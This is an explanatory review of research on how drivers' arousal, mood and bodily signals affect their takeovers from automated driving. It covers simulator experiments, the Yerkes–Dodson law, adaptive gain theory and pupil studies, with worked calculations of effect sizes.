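If any clear request is enough, a more alarming one should add little. Experiments on the sound of the request have had mixed results. Hu and Hu (2024), in *Investigating the effect of auditory takeover request signals frequency on drivers*, found that the pitch of the sound affected drivers' stress but had no significant effect on their takeovers. In *Exploring the Influence of Driver Affective State and Auditory Display Urgency* (2023), however, drivers took over faster when the sound was higher-pitched and repeated more often. If that result is right, drivers can take over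 faster than they do after an ordinary request, so prior arousal might still help.

Making a takeover request more emotional may be a mistake. Trick and colleagues describe an experiment by Di Stasi's team in which drivers heard a warning sound half a second before a dangerous situation. Highly arousing sounds were worse than more neutral ones at getting drivers to slow down and look in the right places, and only the neutral sounds reduced collisions.

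### Four moods and a four-second warning

Du's team recruited 32 students with an average age of 21 and excluded one from the analysis for not following instructions. Each used a desktop simulator with a 32-inch monitor. While the car drove itself, a tablet to the driver's right played two four-minute clips meant to produce the same emotion. The anger clips showed people being shot in *Schindler's List* and *Cry Freedom*, and the sadness clips were death scenes from *The Champ* and *Finding Neverland*. The happiness clips came from *Bruce Almighty* and *Big Fish*, and the calm clips showed city scenes, trees and flowers.

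Near the end of the second clip, a voice said "takeover" and an icon of red hands on a steering wheel appeared. The car was then four seconds away from a construction zone, a cyclist, a police car on the shoulder or a swerving vehicle, and the driver was supposed to move into the left lane. Each driver did four takeovers, one in each intended mood. Takeover time ended at the first deliberate steering or pedal input, judged by much the same threshold as Gold's team used.

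After each takeover, the students rated how pleasant and how aroused they had felt during the clips. The team classified the takeovers by these ratings and discarded the neutral ones. The emotions in the table are typical examples of each combination of pleasantness and arousal.

| Rated mood | Takeover time (± standard error) | Peak acceleration | Peak jerk | Lowest time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
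| Unpleasant, low arousal (sad) | 1.88 ± 0.09 s | 6.56 m/s² | 113 m/s³ | 0.98 s |
| Unpleasant, high arousal (angry) | 1.69 ± 0.07 s | 6.14 m/s² | 115 m/s³ | 0.77 s |
| Pleasant, low arousal (calm) | 1.79 ± 0.07 s | 5.85 m/s² | 94 m/s³ | 0.72 s |
| Pleasant, high arousal (happy) | 1.88 ± 0.16 s | 3.95 m/s² | 42 m/s³ | 0.67 s |

Neither arousal (p = 0.57) nor valence (p = 0.84) had a significant effect on takeover time. If arousal made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. Angry drivers were the fastest and happy drivers tied for slowest, although both groups were high in arousal.

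Mood did affect how people drove after they took over. Drivers in a pleasant mood had lower peak acceleration (p = 0.04) and lower peak jerk (p = 0.01), so their manoeuvres were smoother. Du and colleagues explain this with the "broaden-and-build" theory, according to which pleasant emotions widen a person's attention and the range of actions that come to mind. A cheerful driver might therefore be more likely than an angry or sad one to notice the empty lane instead of fixing on the obstacle. Lowest time to collision didn't differ significantly between moods, but the team had to exclude five crashes, the worst takeovers, from that measure.

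There was also a trend towards lower peak acceleration with high arousal (p = 0.08), which surprised the researchers. They suggest that arousal mobilises attention and effort, which may improve the quality of a takeover even if it doesn't make it faster. But most of the trend comes from drivers in a pleasant mood, whose peak acceleration was 1.9 m/s² lower with high arousal than with low. Among drivers in an unpleasant mood, the difference was only 0.4 m/s². The experiment was too small to show whether this contrast is real. If it is, high arousal lowers peak acceleration mainly when drivers are happy and excited, and has little effect when they are angry.

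### How large an effect the experiment could have missed

A result can be non-significant because there is no effect or because there is too little data to detect one. The standard errors in the table roughly show which effects are still possible.

Averaging the two low-arousal moods gives a takeover time of 1.835 seconds, and averaging the two high-arousal moods gives 1.785 seconds. High arousal was therefore faster by 0.05 seconds. If the four standard errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is

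$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09^2 + 0.07^2 + 0.07^2 + 0.16^2}{4}} \approx 0.104 \text{ s}$$

A 95% range extends about twice that far in each direction, from 0.15 seconds slower with high arousal to 0.25 seconds faster. At 35 mph, the speed limit in the experiment, a car covers 15.6 metres a second, so highly aroused drivers might travel up to 2.4 metres farther before reacting, or up to 4 metres less.

The range is approximate because the errors aren't independent. The same people appear in several groups, and someone who is quick when angry is probably quick when calm too, which would make the true range narrower. The calculation also gives the four moods equal weight, although the students' ratings didn't divide evenly between them. The team's own statistical model gives nearly the same range if its estimate was also 0.05 seconds. Its F value for arousal was 0.32, and the square root of that, 0.57,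 is the size of the effect divided by its standard error. The standard error would then be about 0.09 seconds, and the range would run from 0.13 seconds slower to 0.23 seconds faster.

This is useful evidence against a large effect. At least at town speeds, a driver aroused by an exciting film is unlikely to gain more than a car length on one who has been looking at flowers. The 0.62-second difference in the 50-minute quiz experiment is far outside the range, but that experiment compared bored people with occupied ones, so its result could easily be true as well.

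The evidence is much weaker for the claim Du's team actually make, that the benefits of arousal in manual driving do not carry over to takeovers. Trick and colleagues measured a benefit of 23 milliseconds. To detect an effect that small four times out of five, an experiment needs a standard error of about 8 milliseconds. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so Du's team would have needed more than a hundred times as many takeovers. Even if arousal helped as much after a takeover request as it did in the photograph experiment, the Michigan result would probably have looked the same.

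Du's experiment also did not test whether the request was responsible, because every takeover came with one. Testing this would require a second set of takeovers in which the car failed silently and drivers had to notice the hazard themselves. If arousal sped up the silent takeovers and made no difference to the announced ones, the request would be the likely reason.

### How far the result reaches

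The students rated their arousal after the takeover. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the takeover may have affected the ratings, since someone who has nearly hit a cyclist may remember the film as more exciting than it was. Such errors put some calm drivers in the high-arousal group and some excited drivers in the low-arousal group, which tends to hide a real difference between the groups.

The set-up also made the request unusually easy to respond to. The film played on a fixed tablet, so nobody had to put anything down. Every student had confirmed during practice that the request was audible over the film, and had also practised a takeover without advance notice. All four events required the same lane change around a hazard ahead, whereas when lane markings disappear, the driver first has to work out what is wrong. Everyone also had to hurry because they had only four seconds to act,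 which may have hidden differences that a longer time budget would reveal.

The biggest limitation is that "low arousal" in this experiment meant feeling sad or calm after eight minutes of video, not being drowsy. The null result therefore can't be extended to drivers who are falling asleep. In Tomzig's simulator, an alarm was not enough to undo the effects of medium or deep sleep.

### Automatic braking and deliberate lane changes

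In Du's experiment, mood changed how people drove but had no detectable effect on when they began. A theory from research on phone conversations while driving might explain why. In *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance*, Engstrom, Markkula and Victor (2017) proposed the cognitive control hypothesis, that cognitive load impairs only the parts of driving that rely on cognitive control and leaves automatic parts unchanged or even improves them. Cognitive control is the deliberate mental effort that people need for unfamiliar tasks and for tasks in which the same signal calls for different responses at different times.

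Braking for a looming object is the clearest case of an automatic response. As a car nears an obstacle, the obstacle's image expands on the driver's retina, and when it expands fast, the driver nearly always has to brake. Repetition has made that link automatic. Brake lights are different, because drivers often see them come on without needing to brake. Engström, Markkula and colleagues (2018), in *Simulating the effect of cognitive load on braking responses*, cite an experiment in which the lead car braked with its brake lights disabled. A mental task did not slow drivers' responses, provided that nothing earlier in the scene had let them predict the braking.

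The distance to the car ahead matters for the same reason. From earlier experiments, Engström and colleagues took two lines that relate braking time in milliseconds to the time gap $h$ between the cars, in seconds:

$$\text{without a mental task: } 445h + 286 \qquad \text{with a mental task: } 882h - 112$$

With a gap of one second, these give 731 milliseconds without the mental task and 770 with it, so the task adds hardly any delay. With a gap of two seconds, they give 1,176 and 1,652 milliseconds, so the task adds almost half a second. When the cars are close together, looming begins almost at once and everyone reacts to it. When they are farther apart, a driver with attention to spare can react to the brake lights, while a preoccupied driver doesn't react until the car looms.

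Their simulation treats the decision to brake as a total, $A$, that builds up until it reaches a threshold:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = w_L L(t) + w_b b + c + \varepsilon(t)$$

Here $L(t)$ is how fast the lead car's image expands (looming), and $b$ is 1 while its brake lights are on. The weights $w_L$ and $w_b$ represent how automatic each response has become, so the weight for looming is large and the weight for brake lights is small. The term $c$ is the added input from cognitive control, and $\varepsilon(t)$ is random noise. A mental task sets $c$ to zero, and the brake lights alone are then too weak to make the driver brake.

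Changing lanes at a takeover takes more deliberation, because the driver has to check the mirror, judge a gap and decide whether to pull out or stop. Engström's team report that mental tasks impair the judgement of gaps at junctions, which is a similar skill. If arousal and mood also act mainly on cognitive control, they would barely affect a driver's first press of the brake but could affect everything after it. Du's experiment measured takeover time only up to the first real input on the wheel or pedals, so this measure could easily have missed an effect on the decision to change lanes.

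This explanation has two weaknesses. First, the hypothesis is about cognitive load, and an excited driver doesn't necessarily have less mental capacity to spare. Second, the hypothesis itself implies that most drivers should need cognitive control to respond to a takeover request, rather than responding reflexively, until they have had a good deal of practice. The signal is unfamiliar to most of them, and it may call for braking on one occasion and steering on another.

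Looming is not much help at that point either. At constant speed, the image of a stationary obstacle expands at a rate roughly proportional to the inverse square of the time left before collision. With 4 seconds left, the image expands at less than a third of the rate it will reach 1.8 seconds later, about when Du's drivers made their first input. Drivers who waited for looming to make them brake would waste much of the warning time.

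### Later work on emotion

The 2023 experiment on urgent sounds also compared angry drivers with neutral ones, and its results were very similar to Du's. The 36 participants played an online game on a tablet between takeovers, so they were busier than Du's film-watchers. The sound of the request affected takeover time, but anger did not. However, angry drivers drove faster, took longer to change lanes and turned the wheel less. *Exploring the Influence of Anger on Takeover Performance in Semi-automated Vehicles* (2020), a Virginia Tech account of the same experiment, interprets the neutral drivers' lower speeds and larger steering angles as signs that they began the lane change earlier. On that reading, anger delayed the decision but not the first response, as the cognitive control hypothesis predicts if anger uses up cognitive control.

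*ViE-Take* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset of 252 emotional takeovers by 21 people aged 23 to 29, each of whom completed three in each of four moods. They watched films and social media clips in a simulated car travelling at 60 km/h, and the takeover request came about 100 metres, or 6 seconds, before an obstacle. The clips for the bored, low-arousal mood included lectures on mathematical analysis. Reaction time, measured from the request until the driver pressed a button on the steering wheel, averaged 1.66 seconds.

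The two low-arousal moods had opposite results. Calm, contented drivers had the largest share of fast reactions, with 42% under 1.22 seconds. Drivers in the unpleasant low-arousal mood had many slow ones, with 27% over 2.10 seconds. If reaction times followed a normal curve and mood made no difference, each figure would be about 16%. These results count against a simple link between arousal and speed, since calm and bored drivers are both low in arousal. They also count against the idea that the request makes a driver's prior state irrelevant, because mood seems to have mattered even though arousal doesn't explain the difference between the two groups.

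More aroused drivers were also more likely to say afterwards that they had been "not ready" for the takeover, though that answer may partly reflect how the takeover had gone. Across the whole dataset, higher arousal went with smaller steering and braking movements, which resembles the trend in Du's data. Wang and colleagues report no such correlation between arousal and reaction time. The correlations they do report are weak. The one for steering, −0.18, accounts for about 3% of the variation. The significance levels also probably overstate the evidence, because they are about what 252 independent takeovers would give, but each driver contributed 12.

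The dataset only partly agrees with Du's experiment on valence. Observers rated takeover quality highest for calm, contented drivers and lowest for those in unpleasant moods. But more pleasant moods were associated with a shorter minimum time to collision, and so a smaller safety margin. Happy drivers also had the shortest average time to collision in Du's table, though those differences were not significant.

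The type of hazard may matter more than what the driver was doing beforehand. In *When Context Dominates*, drivers faced either a pedestrian or a crash while holding a conversation, doing a memory task or doing nothing else. They responded faster and more steadily to the crash, and the extra tasks affected their control of the car less than the type of hazard did. Those tasks varied cognitive load, which is only loosely comparable to arousal, but the result fits the idea that events at the takeover matter more than the driver's prior state.

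The clearest evidence against the position comes from professional drivers. *Exploring driving anger-caused impairment of takeover performance among professional taxi drivers* (Pan, Payre and colleagues, 2024) found that angry drivers took longer to take over than calm ones and drove worse afterwards. They also had a narrower field of attention and were poorer at perceiving hazards. The 47 taxi drivers used a partially automated car in a simulator. The car started one kind of takeover, and the driver started the other two, one necessary and one optional.

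The effects of anger varied with the kind of takeover. This could be because the request protects against those effects, or because having to take over differs from choosing to. Differences between the drivers may also explain part of the contrast with the student experiments, because a taxi driver who is angry about traffic may still be angry at takeover, whereas a student's anger about a film scene is unrelated to the road. Evidence on fear is also lacking. Monash University's *Handover and emotion*, an outline for a doctoral project, includes the question of whether anxious drivers delay or resist taking control.

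The angry drivers in the taxi experiment were more aroused and slower, though the experiment can't separate the effect of arousal from that of the unpleasant mood. This result is hard to reconcile with either the view that the request makes prior state unimportant or the view that more arousal is always better.

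## The case for a middle level of arousal

Drivers take over badly when they have just woken up, and the experiment on taxi drivers suggests they also do when angry. Both results would fit an inverted-U curve, with performance best at a middle level of arousal. Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Pupillary dynamics during hands-off L2 driving and transitions of control*, write that a safe driver should be at the top of this curve, although they call the curve hypothetical.

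The inverted-U curve relating arousal to performance comes from an experiment on mice, which supports much less than people usually claim. Later theories give better reasons to expect performance to peak at a middle level of arousal, but nobody has yet shown such a peak in takeovers.

### Forty mice and an electric shock

Yerkes and Dodson (1908), in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, asked whether stronger punishment makes an animal learn faster. They had 40 mice choose between a white box and a black one, and swapped the boxes' positions so that the mice had to learn the colour. A mouse that stepped into the black box got a shock from wires in the floor. Each mouse had ten tests every morning until it made no mistakes for three days in a row. Its score was the number of tests it needed before the mistakes stopped.

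The researchers expected learning to speed up as the shock got stronger, until the shock became harmful. But in their first set of mice, those given a medium shock learned fastest, forming a perfect habit after 80 tests on average. Only one mouse in four had learned after 20 days with a weak shock, and mice given a strong shock were also slower.

To save time, Yerkes and Dodson made the boxes much easier to tell apart for the second set of mice, and this time the strongest shock worked best. They suspected that the difficulty of the choice explained the contradiction, so they gave a third set two boxes that were very hard to tell apart.

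| Difficulty of telling the boxes apart | Mice per shock strength | Shock strengths tried (arbitrary units) | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | Five, from 135 to 420 | 420 |
| Medium | 4 | Three: about 125, 300 and 500 | 300 |
| Hard | 2 | Four, from 135 to 420 | 195 |

They concluded that the harder the choice, the weaker the shock that produces the fastest learning.

The evidence for this is thin. The easy version showed no peak because the researchers stopped at 420 units to avoid injuring the mice. Mice on the medium version learned more slowly at about 500 units, but no mice on the easy version received that shock, and none on the medium version received 420 units. The best shock could therefore have been the same for both versions. Yerkes and Dodson admitted that testing three strengths might have missed the best one, though they doubted it because of their experience with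 more than two hundred other mice. The claim about difficulty rests mostly on the hard version, which used eight mice.

They also observed that mice under strong shocks chose as quickly as mice under weak ones, but less carefully. This matters more for drivers than the curve does. If drivers behave similarly, too much arousal would harm the quality of a takeover without changing how long it takes.

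### From shocks to arousal

Yerkes and Dodson varied punishment and measured learning over days or weeks, but they did not measure how aroused the mice were. Teigen (1994), in *Yerkes-Dodson*, notes that the law originally related the strength of a stimulus to habit formation, for discriminations of varying difficulty, and that later investigators and textbooks produced different versions. According to Wikipedia's *Yerkes–Dodson law*, only ten articles cited the experiment in the half century after it, but four of them called its findings a law.

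Recent papers describe the law in different terms from the 1908 experiment, which tested the effect of shock on learning. Goodridge and colleagues cite the experiment for the claim that performance rises steadily with arousal on simple tasks and follows an inverted U on difficult ones. *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function* (Aston-Jones and Cohen, 2005), a review of the brain's arousal system, states that performance on most tasks is best at an intermediate level of arousal, without distinguishing simple tasks from difficult ones.

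The broader law could still be true, but the mouse experiments are poor evidence for it. The mice received a shock after a mistake and had weeks to learn from it, whereas a driver is already calm or agitated when the takeover request comes and has to act within seconds. Support for an inverted U in takeovers has to come from a theory of why performance falls at both low and high arousal, or from experiments on drivers.

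### Narrowed attention and shrunken attention

One explanation for the fall in performance at high arousal is that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues a person uses, as Easterbrook (1959) proposed in *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*. People first stop using peripheral cues, which are relevant only now and then, and keep using the central ones. Up to a point this helps, because most of the cues they ignore are irrelevant, but as arousal rises further, they begin to miss cues they need.

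This would also explain why difficulty matters. A driver braking for a wreck straight ahead needs to see little more than the wreck, but a driver changing lanes around it also needs to check the mirror, the gap in the next lane and the speed of the car approaching in it. Narrowed attention would therefore harm the lane change at a level of arousal that leaves braking unaffected. The angry taxi drivers' narrower field of attention fits this explanation, though their mood could also explain it.

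The simplest explanation for why performance falls at low arousal is that drowsy people notice less. The ergonomists Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed another explanation, that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little. If they are right, a driver who has had nothing to do for half an hour would have less attention available when the takeover request arrives, and could be overwhelmed by a situation that is normally manageable.

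If drowsiness is the problem, a driver who is idle but wide awake should take over well, but if capacity has shrunk to fit the demand, that driver should still struggle. The fatigue experiments don't show which explanation is right, because their idle drivers were nearly always drowsier as well. Shrinking capacity also explains only the low end of the curve, so the fall in performance at the high end still needs another explanation, such as Easterbrook's.

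### A peak that can move

The inverted U is hard to refute unless someone says in advance where the peak lies. Suppose performance $P$ depends on arousal $a$ through the simplest possible curve of this shape:

$$P(a) = P_{\max} - k(a - a^*)^2$$

Here $a^*$ is the best level of arousal and $k$ sets how fast performance falls on either side. An experiment that compares a low level, $a_L$, with a high one, $a_H$, should then find a difference of

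$$P(a_H) - P(a_L) = 2k\,(a_H - a_L)\left(a^* - \frac{a_H + a_L}{2}\right)$$

The more aroused drivers do better if performance peaks at an arousal level above the midpoint of the two levels being compared, worse if it peaks below the midpoint, and equally well if it peaks exactly there.

The curve can fit any comparison of two groups if the location of its peak is unknown. The drivers who reacted more slowly after an hour-long film could have been to the left of the peak, the angry taxi drivers to the right, and the students in Du's experiment, whose arousal made no detectable difference, on both sides. None of the three experiments measured where the peak was, so none of them is evidence for the curve.

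Adding a third level helps, because the middle group can't do worst if the curve is right. But if the most aroused group does best, the peak could still lie above the levels tested. The claim about difficulty is easier to refute. If drivers do best at a higher level of arousal in a hard takeover than in an easy one, the Yerkes–Dodson law is wrong about takeovers.

### Adaptive gain theory

Aston-Jones and Cohen's adaptive gain theory offers a neural explanation for why performance peaks at a middle level of arousal. It concerns the locus coeruleus, a cluster of about 16,000 neurons on each side of the human brainstem. These neurons are the cerebral cortex's only source of norepinephrine, a signalling chemical.

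Much of norepinephrine's effect is to change how strongly other neurons respond to the signals they already receive. Aston-Jones and Cohen call this responsiveness gain, and express a neuron's activity, between 0 and 1, as

$$\text{activity} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{gain} \times \text{net input})}}$$

With a gain of 1, a neuron that receives an excitatory input of 1 has an activity of 0.73, and one that receives an inhibitory input of −1 has an activity of 0.27. If the gain rises to 3, these become 0.95 and 0.05, so the two responses are much easier to tell apart. But higher gain also amplifies noise. A stray input of 0.3 produces an activity of 0.57 at the lower gain and 0.71 at the higher one. Extra gain is therefore most useful if it comes when the important signal is strong.

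Bursts of firing in the locus coeruleus seem to provide this timing. In the experiments that Aston-Jones and Cohen review, monkeys released a lever when they saw a target light and ignored a similar light that appeared four times as often. When a monkey was performing well, its locus coeruleus fired at a moderate, steady rate, with a burst about 100 milliseconds after each target. The monkey released the lever about 200 milliseconds after the burst began. Impulses take 60 to 70 milliseconds to reach the front of the cortex, so norepinephrine could arrive in time to help with that response. The bursts were also timed more closely to the monkey's response than to the light, which suggests that they come from the decision to act and help carry it out.

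At other times the steady rate was high, and the bursts shrank or disappeared. The monkeys then released the lever for the wrong light more often, and their response times varied more. On this theory, gain was high all the time, so irrelevant signals got through as easily as relevant ones. When the locus coeruleus fires slowly, the animal is drowsy. *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection* summarises the theory as predicting that bursts are strong when steady activity is moderate and weak when it is low or high.

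Computer models suggest why neurons in the locus coeruleus don't combine a high steady firing rate with strong bursts. When the neurons are closely coupled, random firing in one tends to be canceled out by the others, but a real signal makes them all fire at once. When the coupling loosens, each neuron fires more on its own and the joint burst weakens. A stronger constant input has the same effect. Another reason may lie in the cells that norepinephrine (also called noradrenaline) acts on. According to *The role of noradrenaline in cognition and cognitive disorders*, moderate amounts act on one type of receptor, while the larger amounts released under stress also act on two less sensitive types.

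Preliminary drug experiments suggest that the locus coeruleus affects performance and doesn't merely reflect it. When researchers injected an unusually distractible monkey with a drug that lowered this region's steady activity, the bursts grew and the monkey made fewer errors. A drug that raised steady activity in other monkeys made them perform worse.

Poth suggests that the steady release of norepinephrine may correspond to tonic alertness. If so, a driver with moderate tonic arousal should release the strongest burst of norepinephrine in response to a takeover request. The driver's prior state would then determine how much the request could rouse them, which conflicts with the view that the request makes prior arousal unimportant.

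An overexcited driver won't necessarily take over slowly. Aston-Jones and Cohen think a high steady firing rate helps an animal give up a task that is no longer rewarding and look for a better one. When experimenters swapped the target light and the distractor, the steady rate rose until the monkey had learned the new rule. A driver absorbed in a game also has to switch tasks, so a high steady rate might help them drop the game, even if it makes them more distractible once they are driving.

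A rival account, the network reset theory, matches what happens in a takeover even more closely. *Locus Coeruleus Norepinephrine in Learned Behavior* describes how, in this theory, situations that call for a change of behaviour briefly activate the locus coeruleus, which then resets activity across the brain. According to the same review, adaptive gain theory doesn't explain which events would make the locus coeruleus switch between its two patterns, which makes it hard to predict the pattern a driver will be in after 20 minutes of a film.

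### Why researchers measure the pupil

Researchers can't record from drivers' brainstems with electrodes, so they measure pupil size. In a monkey recording that Aston-Jones and Cohen reproduce, pupil size closely tracked the firing rate of a neuron in the locus coeruleus. Other teams have widened the pupils of monkeys and rats by stimulating the locus coeruleus. Researchers therefore treat pupil size before an event as a rough sign of steady activity there, and the widening afterward as a rough sign of a burst.

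The results of an experiment on people matched the theory's prediction. Participants had to tell tones apart, and both the difficulty and the reward increased as they went on. They could return to the easy tones at any time. Early in each series, their pupils were relatively small and widened a lot at each tone. As errors made the task less profitable, their baseline pupil size increased and their pupils widened less at each tone. The baseline was largest when they gave up and started again.

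The link between pupil size and locus coeruleus activity is indirect. Aston-Jones and Cohen knew of no pathway from the locus coeruleus that could explain it, and thought a common source might be driving both. In *Graded recruitment of pupil-linked neuromodulation by parametric stimulation of the vagus nerve*, Mridha, de Gee and colleagues (2021) found that pupil widening in mice also tracked the activity of nerve fibres that release acetylcholine, a different signalling chemical, so researchers can't tell from pupil size which system is active.

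### Pupils at a takeover request

Goodridge's team took these measurements from 38 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds, using a driver monitoring camera to record their pupils under constant lighting. Each person did two drives of about 35 minutes. In one drive, while the car drove itself, they heard a string of digits and had to repeat the digit from two places back. Each drive had ten cycles, each with half a minute of manual driving, about two minutes of hands-off automation and then a takeover request. In four of the ten cycles, the car ahead braked hard, leaving 3 or 5 seconds to a collision, while the other six were harmless.

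The memory task raised mean pupil diameter during automated driving from 3.83 to 4.12 mm when there was no car ahead, and only three drivers' pupils got smaller. The researchers measured the pupil response to a takeover request by subtracting average pupil size in the half-second before the request from the average between 0.3 and 1.8 seconds after it. The larger a driver's pupils were before the request, the smaller this response was.

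Chance fluctuation alone can produce a result like this. Pupil size varies constantly, and a pupil that happens to be unusually large will probably shrink over the next second whether or not anything happens. This regression to the mean would make large pupils appear to respond weakly to any event.

Goodridge and colleagues removed this effect with a method that Mridha's team had used on mice. They measured how much pupils of each size changed over a similar interval when there was no takeover request, and fitted a curve to these spontaneous changes. For each real request, they subtracted the change predicted by the curve from the change they observed. For example, if a 4.1 mm pupil normally shrinks by 0.03 mm without a request but widens by 0.02 mm after one, the corrected response is 0.05 mm.

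The relationship survived the correction. For harmless requests without the memory task, the response fell by 0.352 mm for every extra millimetre of baseline before the correction, and by 0.298 mm after it. Take one driver whose pupils measure 3.8 mm before the request and another whose pupils measure 4.1 mm. The second driver's response should be smaller by

$$0.298 \times (4.1 - 3.8) \approx 0.089 \text{ mm}$$

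compared with 0.106 mm without the correction. Regression to the mean therefore explains only about 15% of the original relationship.

With the full equation, including its published intercept of 1.136, the corrected response is about zero for the first driver and −0.086 mm for the second. The negative value means that the second driver's pupils shrank more than they would have without a request. A weak burst should widen the pupil only a little, but there is no obvious reason for it to make the pupil shrink. Something else may have affected the measurement, such as a glance at a brighter part of the scene.

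These results fit only half of adaptive gain theory, which predicts that responses grow as baseline arousal rises from low to moderate, then shrink as it rises further. Goodridge's team modelled the effect of baseline pupil size as a straight line, which can't show a peak. In this model, the drivers with the smallest pupils had the largest responses. Few of the drivers were probably very drowsy, since they drove by hand every couple of minutes, so the experiment may not have covered the range where responses grow with arousal.

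Mridha and colleagues did test for a peak. They stimulated a nerve in the necks of four mice and found that, after the same correction, the pupils widened most when they started at a medium size. A curve fitted the data better than a straight line, though the effect was weak. An electric pulse to a nerve also differs greatly from a warning tone in a car.

### A smaller response is not a slower driver

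Goodridge's team found no reliable sign that drivers with larger pupil responses reacted sooner, as they should have if a strong burst helps people respond. For harmless requests without the memory task, the published estimates imply that a pupil response 0.1 mm larger went with a reaction time between 1% shorter and 2.4% longer. Reaction times were about a second, so drivers with the larger response reacted at most about 10 milliseconds sooner. The memory task enlarged the pupils but didn't change reaction times.

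The team also measured how much the pupil fluctuated from moment to moment just before the request. In laboratory vigilance tests, more fluctuation goes with slower responses. The team found a hint of the same link among the drivers when it smoothed the signal over 50 milliseconds, but the link weakened with longer smoothing.

Goodridge and colleagues suggest that the variety of possible responses hid any relationship. Drivers could take over with the wheel, a pedal or a button strapped to the wheel, and these actions take different amounts of time. Most drivers pressed the button in the harmless takeovers, while most used a pedal in the critical ones. The pupil measurement also continued until 1.8 seconds after the request, by which time a typical driver had already responded, so part of the pupil change came too late to have affected the reaction.

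Whatever the reason, a car could not use a small pupil response to predict that its driver would be slow, because the driver's pupils might already have been large. The results also come from Level 2, where drivers had to watch the road throughout, and the memory task left their eyes free. A Level 3 driver reading a tablet has to look up and work out what is happening, and a strong burst of arousal might matter more for that than for pressing a button.

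The drivers' eye movements give limited support to Easterbrook's idea. Before the request, the memory task reduced the vertical spread of their gaze from about 3.4 to 2.4 degrees, which the researchers describe as visual tunnelling. During the takeover, the difference shrank by nearly half, to about half a degree. A memory task raises cognitive load as well as arousal, so either could have narrowed the gaze.

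### An experiment that could find the peak

To test for an inverted U in takeovers, researchers would need at least three levels of arousal, from drowsy through calmly alert to agitated, and two kinds of takeover. The easy one might only require the driver to brake in lane, while the hard one might require finding a gap in traffic and changing lanes. Every driver should do the same task beforehand, with eyes and hands in the same place, and have the same time budget. The researchers should measure arousal before the takeover request, and then both the time and the quality of the takeover, because the strongly shocked mice were careless but no slower.

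The Yerkes–Dodson law predicts that the middle group will do best in the hard takeover, and that the best level of arousal for the easy takeover will be the same or higher. If performance only rises with arousal, or if the three groups do equally well in both takeovers, the law does not hold for drivers over that range. Testing five levels of arousal would let researchers locate the peak more precisely, and they would be less likely to miss it between two levels, as Yerkes and Dodson may have done.

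Kreuzmair's fatigue experiment comes closest to this design, with four levels of sleepiness and two kinds of takeover. Its takeover times look like an inverted U, but practice can explain the early improvement, and no participant was more than normally alert. The apparent peak came at the same level of fatigue in both kinds of takeover, so it doesn't support the claim about difficulty.

The full experiment would need about 670 drivers, divided into six groups to cover three levels of arousal and two kinds of takeover. In Goncalves's study of drowsy drivers, takeover times within a group had a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 seconds. With that much variation, each group needs about 110 drivers for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 seconds between two groups. Showing that the middle group beats both of the others would take more drivers. Testing each driver several times would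 reduce the number, but people improve so quickly with practice that the order of the tests could create or hide a peak in performance.

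## Whether bodily signals show arousal or something else

Even an experiment with 670 drivers would need to measure each driver's arousal. Researchers usually rely on heart rate, skin conductance or eye measurements, but these also respond to mental effort and stress. If a driver's heart is beating fast when the takeover request comes and the takeover goes badly, high arousal may be the cause. But a hard mental task could have both raised the driver's heart rate and drawn attention away from the road, in which case calming the driver would not help.

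The view that more alertness helps and the view that a middle level is best can be right only if arousal itself affects the takeover. If arousal only accompanies trust, cognitive load or stress, both views are wrong about the cause, even if bodily signals predict takeover performance well.

### What raises heart rate and skin conductance

Fear, excitement and physical movement can also raise heart rate and skin conductance. Deng, Gluck and colleagues (2024) note in *Predicting Driver Takeover Performance in Conditional Automation (Level 3) through Physiological Sensing* that higher skin conductance can mean stronger happiness or stronger anxiety. Grabbing the wheel and braking hard take muscular effort, which raises heart rate regardless of how the driver feels.

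Heart rate and skin conductance can also give different results, because different nerves control them. Sympathetic nerves, which prepare the body for action, speed up the heart, while parasympathetic nerves slow it down. Skin conductance depends on the sweat glands, which only sympathetic nerves control. *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults' Autonomic Arousal* compared unexpected and expected stops by a self-driving car. Skin conductance was higher at the unexpected stop, but the difference in heart rate was not statistically significant. An earlier review, which *Assessing the physiological effect of non-driving-related task performance* summarises, found that skin conductance rose and heart rate fell when automation was on. A researcher who measured only one of these signals might conclude that automation makes drivers tense or that it relaxes them, depending on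 which signal they chose.

Deng's team also found that heart rate and skin conductance followed different patterns in 20 drivers who either watched the road before a takeover or did an easier or harder memory task. During the takeovers, average heart rate was about 3 beats a minute higher after either memory task than after watching the road. Skin conductance at the finger was highest after the easier task, at 4.07 microsiemens, but after the harder task it was 3.69, almost the same as after watching the road.

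### Trust and workload

In *Exploring How Physio-Psychological States Affect Drivers' Takeover Performance in Conditional Automated Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues studied how bodily signals relate to takeovers. Their 42 drivers, aged 23 to 53, each did 21 three-minute simulator drives with a 110 km/h speed limit. During each drive, they either had no other task or did one of six spoken tasks, such as counting down from 3,000 in threes. Near the end, a takeover request gave them 10 seconds before they had to leave by an exit ramp, get around an accident or slow down for fog. After each takeover, they rated their workload and their trust in the automation. The team lost 70 of the 882 takeovers to sensor problems, leaving 812.

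The team averaged the bodily signals over the two minutes before each request, so the takeover could not have affected them. They then fitted a structural equation model, which is a set of regressions solved together. Researchers estimate quantities they can't measure directly, such as trust, from several measurements that tend to rise and fall together. They draw arrows between the quantities in the model, and the software estimates each arrow's strength. A strength of 0.2 means that when the first quantity is one standard deviation higher, the second tends to be 0.2 standard deviations higher, with everything else in the model equal. Multiplying the strengths along a route gives the indirect effect.

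No arrow from a bodily signal straight to takeover time or quality was statistically significant. The only significant routes ran through trust or workload.

| Route | Strengths | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance → trust → takeover time | −0.12 × 0.137 | −0.02 |
| Skin conductance → trust → takeover quality | −0.12 × 0.083 | −0.01 |
| Heart rate variability → workload → takeover time | −0.101 × 0.202 | −0.02 |
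| Breathing → workload → takeover time | 0.082 × 0.202 | 0.02 |
| Eye activity → workload and trust → takeover time | 0.08 × 0.202 + 0.29 × 0.137 | 0.06 |
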